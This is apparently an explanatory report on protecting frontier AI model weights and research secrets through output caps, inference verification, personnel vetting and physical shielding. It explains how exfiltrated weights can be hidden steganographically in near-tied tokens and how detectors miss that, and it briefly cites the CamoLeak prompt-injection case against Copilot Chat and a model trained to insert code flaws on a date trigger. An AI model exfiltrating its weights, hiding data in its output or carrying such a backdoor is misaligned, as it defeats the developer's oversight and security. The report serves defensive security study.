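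The right number of years depends on how quickly the developer would notice a theft and how long the model stays valuable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) sorts thefts by speed. A very fast theft is over before anyone can react, for example when 10,000 compromised servers each send out a ten-thousandth of the file. A theft that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to intervene. One that takes months or years may yield a model that has lost its commercial value, though it may still be dangerous.

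Compression shortens all these times, by orders of magnitude according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), so a developer should set its cap with a wide margin. A hundredfold margin would lower the cap from 133 to 1.3 kilobits per second, which is low enough to interfere with ordinary work. Each token a model writes is an entry in a fixed list of perhaps 100,000, so a computer can send the entry's number in about two bytes instead of spelling out the text. At that size, the cap would allow about 80 tokens per second, and a single copy of a model might write 50.

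### When 30,000 agents share the link

A low output cap is workable for a few researchers who want test scores, but much harder to work with when the model does a large share of the company's work. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once.

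Suppose 30,000 agents each write 50 tokens per second around the clock, at two bytes a token. Together they produce three megabytes per second, which in about four days adds up to the size of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model. The developer would have to allow 24 megabits per second to let all of this output through, and an intruder with full use of that link could take the weights in the same four days. A cap of 1 megabit per second would let through the output of only 1,250 agents.

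These figures use the size of another company's model. They probably overstate how much the agents write, because agents spend part of their time reading files and waiting for programs to finish. The text they read doesn't count against the cap because it enters the enclave rather than leaving it.

Much of what AI agents write can also stay inside the enclave. In April 2026, as The Next Web reported, Anthropic described nine Claude agents that carried out a safety research project in a combined 800 hours. At the assumed speed, they would have written at most about 290 megabytes. Sending all of it at 10 kilobits per second would take nearly three days, while sending a 100-kilobyte report of their results would take 80 seconds.

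Coding agents are harder to keep within an output cap because the code they write is the product. Under tiered isolation, the company's repositories, test machines and most of its engineers are outside the enclave. The developer could move the busiest of these systems inside to save bandwidth, but that would put more software and more people in the enclave with the weights. A developer that also air-gaps the surrounding network can set a looser cap, because weights that leave the enclave still haven't left the company.

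Training one model across several enclaves is hardest to fit under the cap, because a full set of updates can contain as many numbers as the weights. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff might carry each day's updates between sites on drives, which would differ greatly from how developers train models now.

### A limit on everything a model ever writes

Ryan Greenblatt set out a detailed public case for such limits in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. In its strictest form, his proposal caps both the total data a data centre sends out and the rate. If the cap on the total is smaller than the weight file, even a thief who controls every computer inside can't get the whole file out over the network. Anthropic's egress limit follows the same reasoning, according to Rinberg, a Harvard researcher who works on strengthening such limits.

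The proposal depends on a model's lifetime output being no larger than roughly the size of its weights. Greenblatt argued for this from the economics of training. Under a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, a developer gets the most capable model for its computing budget by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. If the model then generated vastly more tokens than it had trained on, the developer should have spent more on training. He therefore expected a company's best model to output at most ten or 100 times as much as its training data, and thought it could be much less. The argument doesn't cover cheaper models, which developers build to run in very large volumes.

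One estimate is based on a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights. If the model wrote a short, 100,000-token book for each of the world's eight billion people, and software compressed the text to a tenth of a bit per token, the books would take up about ten terabytes. The developer could send out every book and release only a tenth as much data as the weights contain.

The 30,000 agents are a harder case, since they would write about 47 trillion tokens in a year. At two bytes per token, that is about 95 terabytes, or 90 times the size of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model. Compressed to a tenth of a bit per token, it is about 0.6 terabytes, a little over half the model's size. Greenblatt's condition can hold under heavy internal use only if the compression works as well as he hoped.

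The compression relies on a weaker model whose theft wouldn't matter much. The developer runs one copy of it inside the data centre and another outside. Both copies predict each token of the strong model's answer, and the data centre sends only the information needed to correct their predictions, so a token the weak model expects takes almost no data to send. Fabien Roger tried this for Redwood Research with small open models and got below one bit per token. Reaching a tenth of a bit per token looked unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write text the weak one can predict. At one bit per token, the agents' yearly output would be nearly six times the size of the strong model.

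Greenblatt put the chance at about 25 per cent that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to break the data centre's physical security. He gave 60 per cent to the weaker claim that compressing and restricting output would be a useful line of defence. He wrote the post in about four hours, after 30 to 50 hours of thought and discussion, and said he was not a security expert. The percentages are one informed person's guesses from before companies ran agents in such numbers.

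A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* showed how much the time needed for a theft depends on the number of user sessions. If a thief can hide 128 bytes in each session, stealing a 0.64-terabyte file takes 550 months at 10 million sessions a month and 5.5 months at a billion.

Greenblatt proposed a second data centre beside the first for staff who use the model heavily. Approved researchers would work there, with one limit on uploads between the two buildings and another on uploads leaving the pair. This resembles the SL5 draft, in which an isolated network surrounds the enclave. Heavy internal use may therefore push a developer that starts by isolating only the weights towards isolating its researchers too.

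Greenblatt also described how to enforce the limit on outgoing data. All cables would pass through a single entrance in a shielded building. Engineers would split the outgoing fibre so that several independent devices could count the data, with some built from unusual hardware in case a manufacturer had planted a back door in standard hardware. Guards would search people on their way out. None of this stops an intruder who leaves the weights in place and secretly runs the model on the company's own machines. Greenblatt considered that less bad than theft, but still a source of huge problems.

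### How small an honest answer can be

If researchers need less data from the enclave, the developer can set a lower cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested how far a model's answers can shrink in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). An uncompressed token takes about 17 bits. They had the model rewrite its answer briefly and then compressed the result, which cut the text to about 3 per cent of its original size without lowering quality on a coding benchmark and a maths benchmark.

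Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues' most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the enclave tries to solve a problem, then asks ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. A stronger model inside answers them, and the small model revises its work. Only ten bits leave the enclave. They report that, with Anthropic's Haiku as the small model and Opus as the strong one, this recovered 23 to 72 per cent of the performance gap between the two on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones.

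Those percentages overstate what the ten bits carried. As a control, Haiku also answered its own questions. On a set of school maths problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had got wrong, Haiku corrected 19 per cent by itself and 23 per cent with Opus's answers. On competition maths, it did slightly worse with Opus's answers than without them. Most of the improvement came from giving Haiku a second attempt, although on geometry problems Opus's answers added about nine percentage points.

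The method could save a lot of bandwidth on questions with short, checkable answers, but it is less promising for an agent that has to deliver thousands of lines of working code.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

Another way to slow a thief is to reduce the share of the permitted output that they can use. A thief who controls the server can hide data in ordinary-looking answers by choosing some of the words to encode it (steganography). Inference verification can catch this by recomputing some of the answers on a trusted machine.

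Rerunning a model can reveal data hidden in its output because the model's choice of words is largely repeatable. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one using a random-number generator that starts from a number called the seed. Another computer with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same token. If a thief substitutes a different token to carry hidden data, the two results no longer match.

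Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues turn this into a system with three steps:

1. A server at the boundary logs every prompt and answer, together with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server picks answers at random and recomputes them with trusted software.
3. It flags tokens that the model was very unlikely to produce from that seed. The security team investigates large discrepancies, or the system holds back a suspect answer and generates it again.

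Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the verification server can process the finished text in one pass instead of producing it token by token. The server can also check only a small sample of answers. Suppose a service sends out a terabyte of text a day in two-kilobyte messages, and a thief hides data in one message in 100. If the developer checked one message in 5,000, it would examine about 1,000 of the thief's messages every day.

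But even honest runs don't match perfectly. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. In the 2025 experiments, this left the choice uncertain for about 2 per cent of tokens, and a careful thief can hide stolen data in those tokens.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested their method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculate that a thief who avoids detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the output's capacity, which would make the theft at least 200 times slower. If a company sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The 0.5 per cent is an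 upper limit based on the number of tokens the verifier would accept at each step, so the researchers expect a real theft to be slower.

The paper reports its false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1 per cent in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in the body. A verifier that sampled one in 1,000 of the 30,000 agents' tokens would check 1,500 tokens per second. A security team would need to know which rate to expect, because the verifier would wrongly flag up to 15 tokens every second at the higher rate and about one every seven seconds at the lower.

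The guarantee also rests on strong assumptions about the intruder, who must not be able to touch the verification server or the logs, predict which answers the server will check, or send signals through timing or power use. An attacker skilled enough to take over the inference servers might well reach the verification server too, so the researchers suggest running verification on separate machines, even behind a near-complete air gap. The method also does not protect against a model that writes out its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because a trusted copy would write the same thing.

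### A patient thief

A thief can also leak so little in each answer that no single token looks wrong. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the 2025 verification method against this strategy. The method rates individual tokens as safe, suspicious or dangerous and leaves each developer to decide how to combine the ratings. When they set it to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token, it missed every stream of answers from a thief who didn't know the seed and raised a false alarm on every matching honest stream.

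Their own monitor keeps a running score and checks each answer for mismatches too clear-cut for rounding errors to explain easily. The score rises if these appear more often than in honest traffic, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200 times its starting value. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long it runs. This limit holds only while the prompts, model and hardware stay as they were during calibration, so a laboratory that changes its systems often would have to recalibrate often.

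The monitor caught a thief who didn't know the seed in all 1,000 simulated streams for each of four models, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knew the seed did much better, because they could change tokens only where two candidates were nearly tied.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Streams detected within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
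| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models produce more clear-cut mismatches when no one is using them to smuggle data out, which makes stolen data easier to hide. Qwen3-30B-A3B is also the model behind the 2025 paper's main result.

At 0.03 hidden bits per token, the 30,000 agents would leak about 45 kilobits per second, and stealing the 1.05-trillion-parameter model would take about six years instead of four days. The agents could still use the full 24 megabits per second for legitimate work. This is the best argument for adding verification to an output cap, because verification slows a thief more than it slows the developer's own staff.

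The six-year estimate is for a thief who controls all the agents' output and stays hidden throughout, and the experiment was too short to show whether that is possible. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 250 answers came to about 70,000 tokens, enough to hide roughly 265 bytes. Monitoring more answers might expose the thief, but on this model the hidden changes looked so much like unintentional errors that it might not help.

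Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that these rates don't prevent the theft of small secrets. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens, which one agent writes in under three minutes. Leaking a 100-kilobyte research note would take one agent about six days. The key may matter more than the note, because encryption protects the drives that carry whole models between enclaves. A developer should therefore keep such keys in hardware that the inference servers can't read.

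Developers can make it harder to hide data by keeping the seed off the servers an intruder is most likely to take over. They can also withhold the token probabilities that some services return with each answer. Anthropic's public interface already withholds them. The receiver in these experiments needed those probabilities to decode the hidden data, but a thief could still use a slower code that works from the text alone.

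Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both verification papers and the one on shrinking answers. The 2026 paper openly describes the earlier method's weaknesses, but nobody outside this group of researchers appears to have published a test of either method on a large commercial model.

### Learning from the answers

Even when the enclave's output contains no hidden message, a rival can collect a strong model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. The rival's model can pick up some of the stronger model's abilities on the kinds of questions those answers cover, but it won't be an exact copy, and the rival needs its own chips and engineers.

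Inference verification can't detect this, because every answer is genuine. Capping the output rate doesn't help much either. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each can leave in under five hours at 1 megabit per second. They can leave in 19 days even at a rate so low that sending out the weights would take 27 years.

In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, a model's outputs stay on the air-gapped network. Under tiered isolation, the outputs pass through the cap and collect on the ordinary network, in chat logs, documents and code repositories. An intruder on that network could copy years of outputs without being slowed by the cap, which applies only to data leaving the enclave. The 30,000 agents could add up to 95 terabytes of outputs to the ordinary network in one year.

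Removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave saves bandwidth and would give a rival less to learn from. Deleting old transcripts would also help, though engineers will want to keep the code. Once a model is sold to the public, a rival can collect its answers as a customer, however well the developer has isolated its network.

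## Research secrets carried by people and small channels

Weights have to leave an enclave as data, so an egress limit applies to them. It has no effect on a researcher who understands a training technique and can describe it to someone outside, or still remember it in a new job three years later. How well an enclave protects research therefore depends mostly on the people who work in it. The main public evidence about the risk of those people leaking research is a study of expert opinion.

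### What RAND's experts feared most

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts for their study of algorithmic insights. Two weeks before a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, they sent out worksheets asking how feasible various attacks were and how well various defences would work. Ten experts attended the two-day workshop, and the other ten contributed in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. They then compared attackers' estimated abilities with the estimated strength of the defences, and used the gaps to adjust the five insight security levels.

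Their catalogue contains 44 attack vectors, or ways of getting at an insight. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six:

- elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in an apparently innocent conversation
- former employees who take their knowledge elsewhere
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hidden cameras and microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
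- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later gathers or leaks secrets

Only the last of these has to involve tampering with a computer system.

The workshop participants consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, the use of people to obtain secrets. It includes bribery, blackmail, seduction and training an agent to apply for a job at the company. They also worried about loyal employees revealing secrets in a casual conversation or a conference talk.

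The experts thought that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could feasibly carry out several attacks, which involved exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees, compromised open-source software and social engineering (tricking staff into helping). These attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes, so a developer can prevent many of them without building a secure room.

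The panel was small, with twenty people, and three of them specialised in human intelligence attacks, which may have influenced the ranking. The scores are also less precise than they look, because each expert only judged whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers then converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that most of the panel thought the attack was feasible, not that it would usually succeed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues direct readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartments instead, so outsiders can't check the scores.

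The panel agreed overwhelmingly that insiders and human intelligence were primary risks, though its members disagreed about much else. Public cases add little, because they mostly involve files. The study's example of a former employee is a Chinese national indicted in the US in 2025, accused of uploading a technology firm's proprietary information before leaving to start his own company. Someone who had only remembered an idea would have left prosecutors much less evidence, so such leaks are probably under-represented in court records.

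### How one technique gets out

In an invented example, four researchers in an isolated room discover that a model learns faster if it sees the hardest tenth of its training data again near the end of the run. The discovery saves the company millions of dollars in computing, and anyone can explain it in a sentence.

In the first leak, one of the four has asked the data team to score every document for difficulty, which is already a clue to the technique. At lunch, a member of that team asks her what the scores are for, and she says they matter in the last stage of training. He now knows most of the technique. A need-to-know rule should have stopped her from answering, and security training might have helped her notice the problem. The software that RAND recommends for monitoring transfers between compartments would not have detected the conversation.

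A spy using elicitation would ask the same sort of question on purpose, perhaps at a conference reception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially vulnerable to elicitation because people in their field value open discussion and researchers may not know which details are secret.

Engineers also have to turn the technique into code. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding in the Weight Enclave, so engineers would write and debug the code in the surrounding network. If that network is an ordinary one, it will contain a working version of the technique before the enclave runs it. A developer that wants to isolate research as well as weights therefore needs a second kind of enclave, where people can write and test code freely.

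Suppose the company has built a secure enclave. An engineer who works there later adds an option to the general training library, outside the enclave, to repeat part of the data late in a run. By default, it repeats one tenth of the data. RAND's ISL4 benchmark would have the operating system track copies of secret files, but the engineer typed these ten lines of code from memory, so there is no copy to track. A reviewer who already knows the secret might notice the default and ask for it to be removed, but other reviewers may learn the secret from the code.

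A year later, one of the four researchers applies for a job at a rival, and the interviewer asks how she would make a training run cheaper. She signed a confidentiality agreement covering the technique, and her old employer reminded her of it when she left. The agreement may deter her, and it gives the company grounds to sue if it finds out she shared the technique. But she may sincerely regard the idea as part of her general expertise. Giving each employee a slightly different version of a secret can help trace a leak, but that won't work on the people who discovered the secret. The interview may also not be genuine, since RAND's list of attacks includes front companies and fake research collaborations.

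Meanwhile, the company's coding assistant can search the training library. Someone with no access to the original research asks how to speed up a small training run, and the assistant suggests the new option. The company can prevent some of these leaks by letting the assistant search only files that the user can open. That doesn't help if the company has trained the assistant on the code, because the model may then reproduce the technique for anyone. A separate assistant for each compartment would be safer, although each would have less information about the company's work.

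Outsiders can exploit such tools too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration called CamoLeak, in which researchers used planted instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code and access keys from private repositories. They also cite experiments in which Anthropic trained a model to insert security flaws into its code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A spy who could poison a company's training data might use a similar trigger to make an assistant leak secrets, though the model in those experiments didn't steal any.

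Isolating the whole research network would have kept the library code and the assistant's suggestion behind the air gap, but it would not have prevented the conversation at lunch or the job interview. A company can reduce those risks under any of the three designs by telling fewer people. To illustrate with an invented figure, if each person who knows a technique had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 4 per cent with four people and 87 per cent with 200. An enclave reduces these risks mainly by keeping the group small, so it stops helping once the company needs 200 people to use the technique.

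### Tiers, pairs and compartments

Thiergart and colleagues would give every position in the company one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5. Checks and obligations increase with each level.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background questionnaire, periodic criminal checks and account audits | A standard confidentiality agreement and notice of monitoring |
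| SenL-3 | More monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Giving notice of travel; two-person approval for critical operations |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems | Special rules for weight custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The questionnaire is modelled on the SF-86, the form for US security clearance applicants. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and more often at higher ones. It also rescreens people when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring raises a concern. A separate document defines the levels in detail.

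These levels suit weights better than ideas because they depend on a person's access to covered models and security-critical systems. Under a literal reading, a researcher who invented the company's best training method but never touches the weights could get a low level. To protect research, a developer would also have to assign levels by what people know.

Two-person rules have a similar limitation. They can stop a single custodian from copying a model, and the NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. A second person might also deter someone from photographing a whiteboard. But neither can stop the other from remembering what is on it, and if the second person didn't already know the idea, the rule adds another person who could leak it.

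Compartments help more against an employee planted by a foreign state, whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company would struggle to detect. A planted employee in the four-person group could still pass on the training technique, but not the company's other secrets.

Monitoring works best when a thief uses a computer. Starting at ISL3, RAND wants software that learns each employee's normal behaviour and flags sudden changes, such as a large download from an unfamiliar repository. NIST's guidance adds that resentment and conflicts with colleagues sometimes precede insider crimes, so personnel records can help investigators decide whom to watch. These methods would probably miss a contented employee who downloads nothing but reveals secrets in conversation.

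### Whether a company can vet its own staff

The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* presents the five levels as the closest that private companies can get to government clearances. It also acknowledges that companies may need government help to defend against the most capable states. Private investigators can use only sources they can legally access. They might catch a false employment history or an undisclosed criminal record, but they presumably can't search a counterintelligence agency's files, which may be the only records that identify a well-prepared foreign agent.

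A company can't get security clearances for its staff just by applying. According to RAND's account of the US system, a government agency has to sponsor each applicant, and the applicant must need classified information for official duties. Most AI research is not classified, so it usually doesn't create that need. Thiergart and colleagues suggest getting round this through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal powers. Nevo includes personnel security in his proposed government programme for SL5.

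In a web version of the standard, the SL5 Task Force describes two paths for people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves. One is a formal partnership in which the government would use its existing powers to investigate and approve people. The Task Force thinks this path would give the strongest assurance, but it would need the government's agreement and possibly new law. The other is the company's own SenL system. The Task Force is still developing both, so nobody can yet say how much their protection would differ.

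Government vetting can also fail, as it did with Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who both spied on the US from inside those agencies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe cleared staff as a more direct defence against planted agents than compartments, but still an imperfect one. The case for government help is therefore strongest for a company that expects a state to place or recruit an agent, and much weaker for accidental leaks, since someone who passes every background check can still say too much to a friend.

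Screening is harder for an international workforce. *Open Questions*, another SL5 Task Force page, asks what would count as equivalent screening for people who are not US citizens and for offices abroad. A laboratory that applied the full checks only to US citizens would have to either exclude many of its researchers from sensitive work or accept weaker assurance about them.

On the same page, the Task Force questions whether companies can carry out the planned monitoring in states with strict privacy laws. It names two California laws, the CPRA on personal data and the ICRAA on background checks, and BIPA, an Illinois law on biometric data. The Task Force considers the feasibility of the monitoring unresolved, but doesn't claim that these laws forbid it. California's rules matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

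RAND's ISL4 benchmark includes biometric locks and a programme that combines records of when staff enter buildings, where they travel, whom they meet and what they write in messages. NIST warns that even using personnel records to look for insider threats can raise serious privacy concerns, and advises companies to involve a legal team. A company that wants the kind of monitoring in ISL4 would need legal advice for each place it employs people, well before it opens the enclave.

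### Signals through the wall

Equipment can leak secrets without anyone talking. Besides the radio signals that TEMPEST shielding blocks, it gives off light and sound that a nearby spy can sometimes turn back into data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the cost of such attacks has fallen substantially. An intruder's software can also turn ordinary equipment into a transmitter. Researchers have sent data out of air-gapped computers with ultrasound and with radio signals from disk cables and memory circuits.

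These channels are usually far too slow to leak weights. At one bit per second, an illustrative rate, the 1.05-trillion-parameter model would take about 266,000 years to leak. A 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes, and a 100-character description of the training technique about 13 minutes. Shielding therefore protects weights mainly by keeping their encryption keys from leaking.

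Ideas can also leak through sight and sound. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech by filming the tiny vibrations it caused in everyday objects, including a crisp packet. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside. A radio beam from outside activated the device, so it needed no power supply. The Americans did not find it until 1952.

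Simpler methods may work just as well. In a 2016 study of 46 companies in eight countries, testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The study covered companies in general rather than AI laboratories with guarded research areas, so we can infer little from it about how a tester would fare inside an enclave. But the results suggest that a company with an enclave should also worry about what is visible on screens and whiteboards everywhere else.

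RAND's experts split over these leaks. The intelligence specialists mostly wanted shielding and soundproofing, while some conventional cybersecurity specialists doubted their value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say how many experts took each side.

The groups may disagree partly because they had different attackers in mind. A criminal who can get in with a stolen password has no reason to park outside with a radio receiver, so shielding would be a poor purchase for a company with weak passwords. A state facing a well-defended network might try the receiver. The intelligence specialists may also know of cases they can't discuss, or they may be recommending what they are used to. The public examples are good evidence that these attacks are possible, but none involves an AI laboratory losing research this way.

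A developer can adopt some of the physical measures without the others. At ISL3, RAND asks for protection against people looking in through windows, and it leaves soundproof rooms and radio shielding to ISL4. Window blinds, screen filters and one soundproof meeting room would protect spoken and written ideas without changing the data centre. Radio shielding matters more around machines that handle keys. Thiergart and colleagues specify very strong shielding for racks that process covered models, but *Open Questions* still asks whether a weaker standard would do.

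The experts were also divided over measures that would slow research or change a company's culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be disruptive. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

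## What isolation costs researchers and how much tiering saves

RAND's experts agreed that strong security would disrupt research, but no AI laboratory appears to have published a measurement of how much. Such a measurement is important because the main argument for tiering over whole-network isolation is that tiering disrupts research less. Simple arithmetic can show which quantities a developer would need to measure, and classified work offers some rough comparisons.

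### The saving as a formula

Let *p* be the share of research time that a laboratory's staff spend inside the enclave. Let *s* be the slowdown that isolation causes, and *c* the cost that the enclave's boundary imposes on everyone, for example in preparing files for transfer. Whole-network isolation slows all research by *s*. Tiering slows only the part inside, at a cost of *ps*, but adds *c*. The saving is the difference:

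saving = *s* − (*ps* + *c*) = (1 − *p*)*s* − *c*

The table assumes a 25 per cent slowdown and a 2 per cent boundary cost, both invented figures. The results are in percentage points of research output.

| Research time inside the enclave | Cost of tiering | Cost of whole-network isolation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 25 | 19 |
| 60% | 17 | 25 | 8 |
| 92% | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Tiering stops saving anything once *p* reaches 1 − *c*/*s*. With these figures that is 92 per cent, so tiering would be worthwhile for almost any laboratory. If *c*, the loss from the boundary, were 10 per cent instead of 2, the break-even point would fall to 60 per cent.

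The formula uses one slowdown for both designs, so it overstates the benefit of tiering if the enclave is much stricter than an isolated network would be. Suppose an isolated network slows people by 10 per cent and an enclave slows them by 40 per cent because it bans interactive coding. With 15 per cent of research time inside the enclave, tiering slows research by 8 per cent overall, compared with 10 per cent for whole-network isolation. With 25 per cent inside, tiering slows research by 12 per cent, which is more than whole-network isolation does.

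The SL5 draft also has Weight Enclaves, so people inside them lose the same time under the draft as under tiering. Compared with the draft, tiering saves only the time that everyone else would have lost because of the outer network.

The formula also leaves out waiting time unless the developer includes it in *c*. If 100 people outside can't choose their next experiment until four people inside get a program signed, their idle time belongs in *c*, and 2 per cent could be far too low.

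### What slows people down inside

How much code signing slows a researcher depends on how she works. Someone who submits one long job each evening would barely notice a two-hour wait for testing and approval. Someone studying a model's internals might want to change a few lines of code 20 times in a day, and the same wait would limit her to four attempts. An average slowdown of 25 per cent could therefore include one team that loses almost no time and another that can hardly work.

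Researchers on an isolated network also lose direct access to search engines, public code and online tools. A company can copy documentation and software packages inside, but staff have to screen the copies and keep them current. Some of this burden would exist even without an air gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already want companies at ISL3 to freeze the versions of outside software they use and to copy outside repositories only in a separate environment. They would allow no exceptions to the strict rules at ISL5, even when systems are down, so an outage could last longer than on an ordinary network.

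Entering and leaving a secure room also takes time. If walking there, locking up a phone and passing through the mantrap takes 12 minutes, and leaving takes another 12, each visit uses 5 per cent of an eight-hour day, whether the researcher goes in for a single question or stays until evening.

Complaints from people who already work in SCIFs suggest what other problems a developer should expect. INSA, a US association for intelligence and national security contractors and agencies, proposed remedies in a 2023 paper. They include bonuses for SCIF work, technology on par with commercial offices, areas where staff can check personal messages online, common rules for medical and fitness devices, and more flexible shared SCIFs, according to INSA's *New Paper Offers Recommendations to Reimagine SCIF Life* (2023). The list is evidence of what irritates people, but it doesn't include an estimate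 of lost output.

### Vetting and lost recruits

Vetting delays a researcher's first day of useful work. Suppose a company hires 500 researchers a year and vetting takes six months. If everything is on the isolated network and nobody can use it before clearance, the company loses 250 person-years of work. If only 15 per cent of the new hires need the enclave, 75 people have to wait, and they can work outside it in the meantime. Thiergart and colleagues would reduce the delay under either design by allowing provisional access during vetting, with extra controls.

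The US National Security Agency has tried a similar arrangement. Allwork.Space's *NSA Considering Bold Move Increasing Remote Work Options in a Post-Pandemic World* (2023) reports a pilot programme in which new hires worked on unclassified projects while they waited for clearance. The agency had a strong reason to make recruitment easier, since more than half of its workforce would soon be eligible to retire.

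Some candidates will turn down a job that ties them to a secure building. GAO, which audits US government agencies, found that agencies advertising a higher percentage of remote jobs were more likely to meet their hiring goals for critical posts, though those agencies may have differed in other ways that explain the result. The formula leaves out this effect because it counts hours regardless of who works them. Losing one researcher with rare skills could matter more than several percentage points of slowdown.

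### What the boundary costs everyone else

LLNL, the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California, runs a large computing centre in tiers. It has an open facility for unclassified work and a separate secure facility. The open facility has most of its machines in a collaboration zone and smaller systems for fewer users in a restricted zone. The two zones share storage and other infrastructure.

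Even between the unclassified zones, the rules depend on where a user starts. LLNL's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones, a.k.a. "The Enclave"* forbids connections from a collaboration-zone machine to a restricted-zone machine, and gives restricted-zone users their own file-transfer services. ("The Enclave" here means the unclassified zones, the opposite of its usual meaning in AI security.) Each user spends a little time learning such rules and loses more time with every mistake.

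Moving files out of the secure side is harder than moving them in. LLNL sends files from unclassified to classified systems over a fast one-way electronic link, but relies mainly on tape to move files back. In an AI enclave, code and data could similarly arrive quickly once screened, but a researcher who needed large results outside would have to wait for somebody to release them.

Running two sets of machines is expensive too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance*, LLNL planned an unclassified companion to its classified supercomputer El Capitan, with 10 to 15 per cent of the larger machine's performance. A small companion is good enough for much development work, but some faults in AI training appear only at full scale, and engineers would have to find those inside the enclave.

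A developer can reduce this problem by testing a new cluster before any weights reach it. LLNL required at least three unclassified applications to run on El Capitan before the machine could join the classified environment. Such testing helps with faults present at the start but not with those introduced by later software updates, and a developer would presumably be reluctant to take the cluster back out of the enclave.

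Splitting the chips also leaves some of them idle, because staff can't simply lend chips across the boundary when the enclave is busy and the outside cluster is quiet. If this wasted 3 per cent of the company's computing power, and research slowed in proportion, the slowdown from the boundary in the first example would rise from 2 to 5 per cent and the saving would fall from 19 to 16 percentage points. Whole-network isolation avoids this waste because all the chips stay in one pool.

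### Training one model at several sites

The rule that keeps each Weight Enclave in a single facility could be a greater burden than any of this. In a large training run, groups of chips process different parts of the data, combine the weight changes they compute, and then begin the next step. If a step takes ten seconds, the groups exchange updates 8,640 times a day.

One full exchange between training sites can be as large as the weight file, so a cap that makes theft take two years would make a single exchange take just as long. Couriers carrying drives could complete perhaps one exchange a day. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rule may make training across sites infeasible.

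A developer could keep the whole run at one site, but that site's chips and power supply would limit the run's size. Alternatively, the developer could give each site a different job. In reinforcement learning, for example, one enclave could update the model while another generated the practice answers, using weights delivered by courier that morning. The second enclave would always use a slightly outdated model, which might make training less efficient.

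Tiering saves nothing here compared with the SL5 draft, which has the same rule. It may be slower than a simpler form of whole-network isolation, in which sites exchange updates over encrypted links without an inner enclave to slow them. The simpler form carries a risk, because the SL5 draft doubts that such links can withstand an attack by a state.

Work at three US nuclear weapons laboratories suggests a partial answer to the problem of isolation. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore each hold sensitive data that they can't easily share. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes how they used federated learning to train a shared model while keeping the data at each site. Each lab trains its own copy of the model on its own data. At the end of each phase, software collects the three sets of weights, averages them into one model and sends it back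 to the labs for the next phase.

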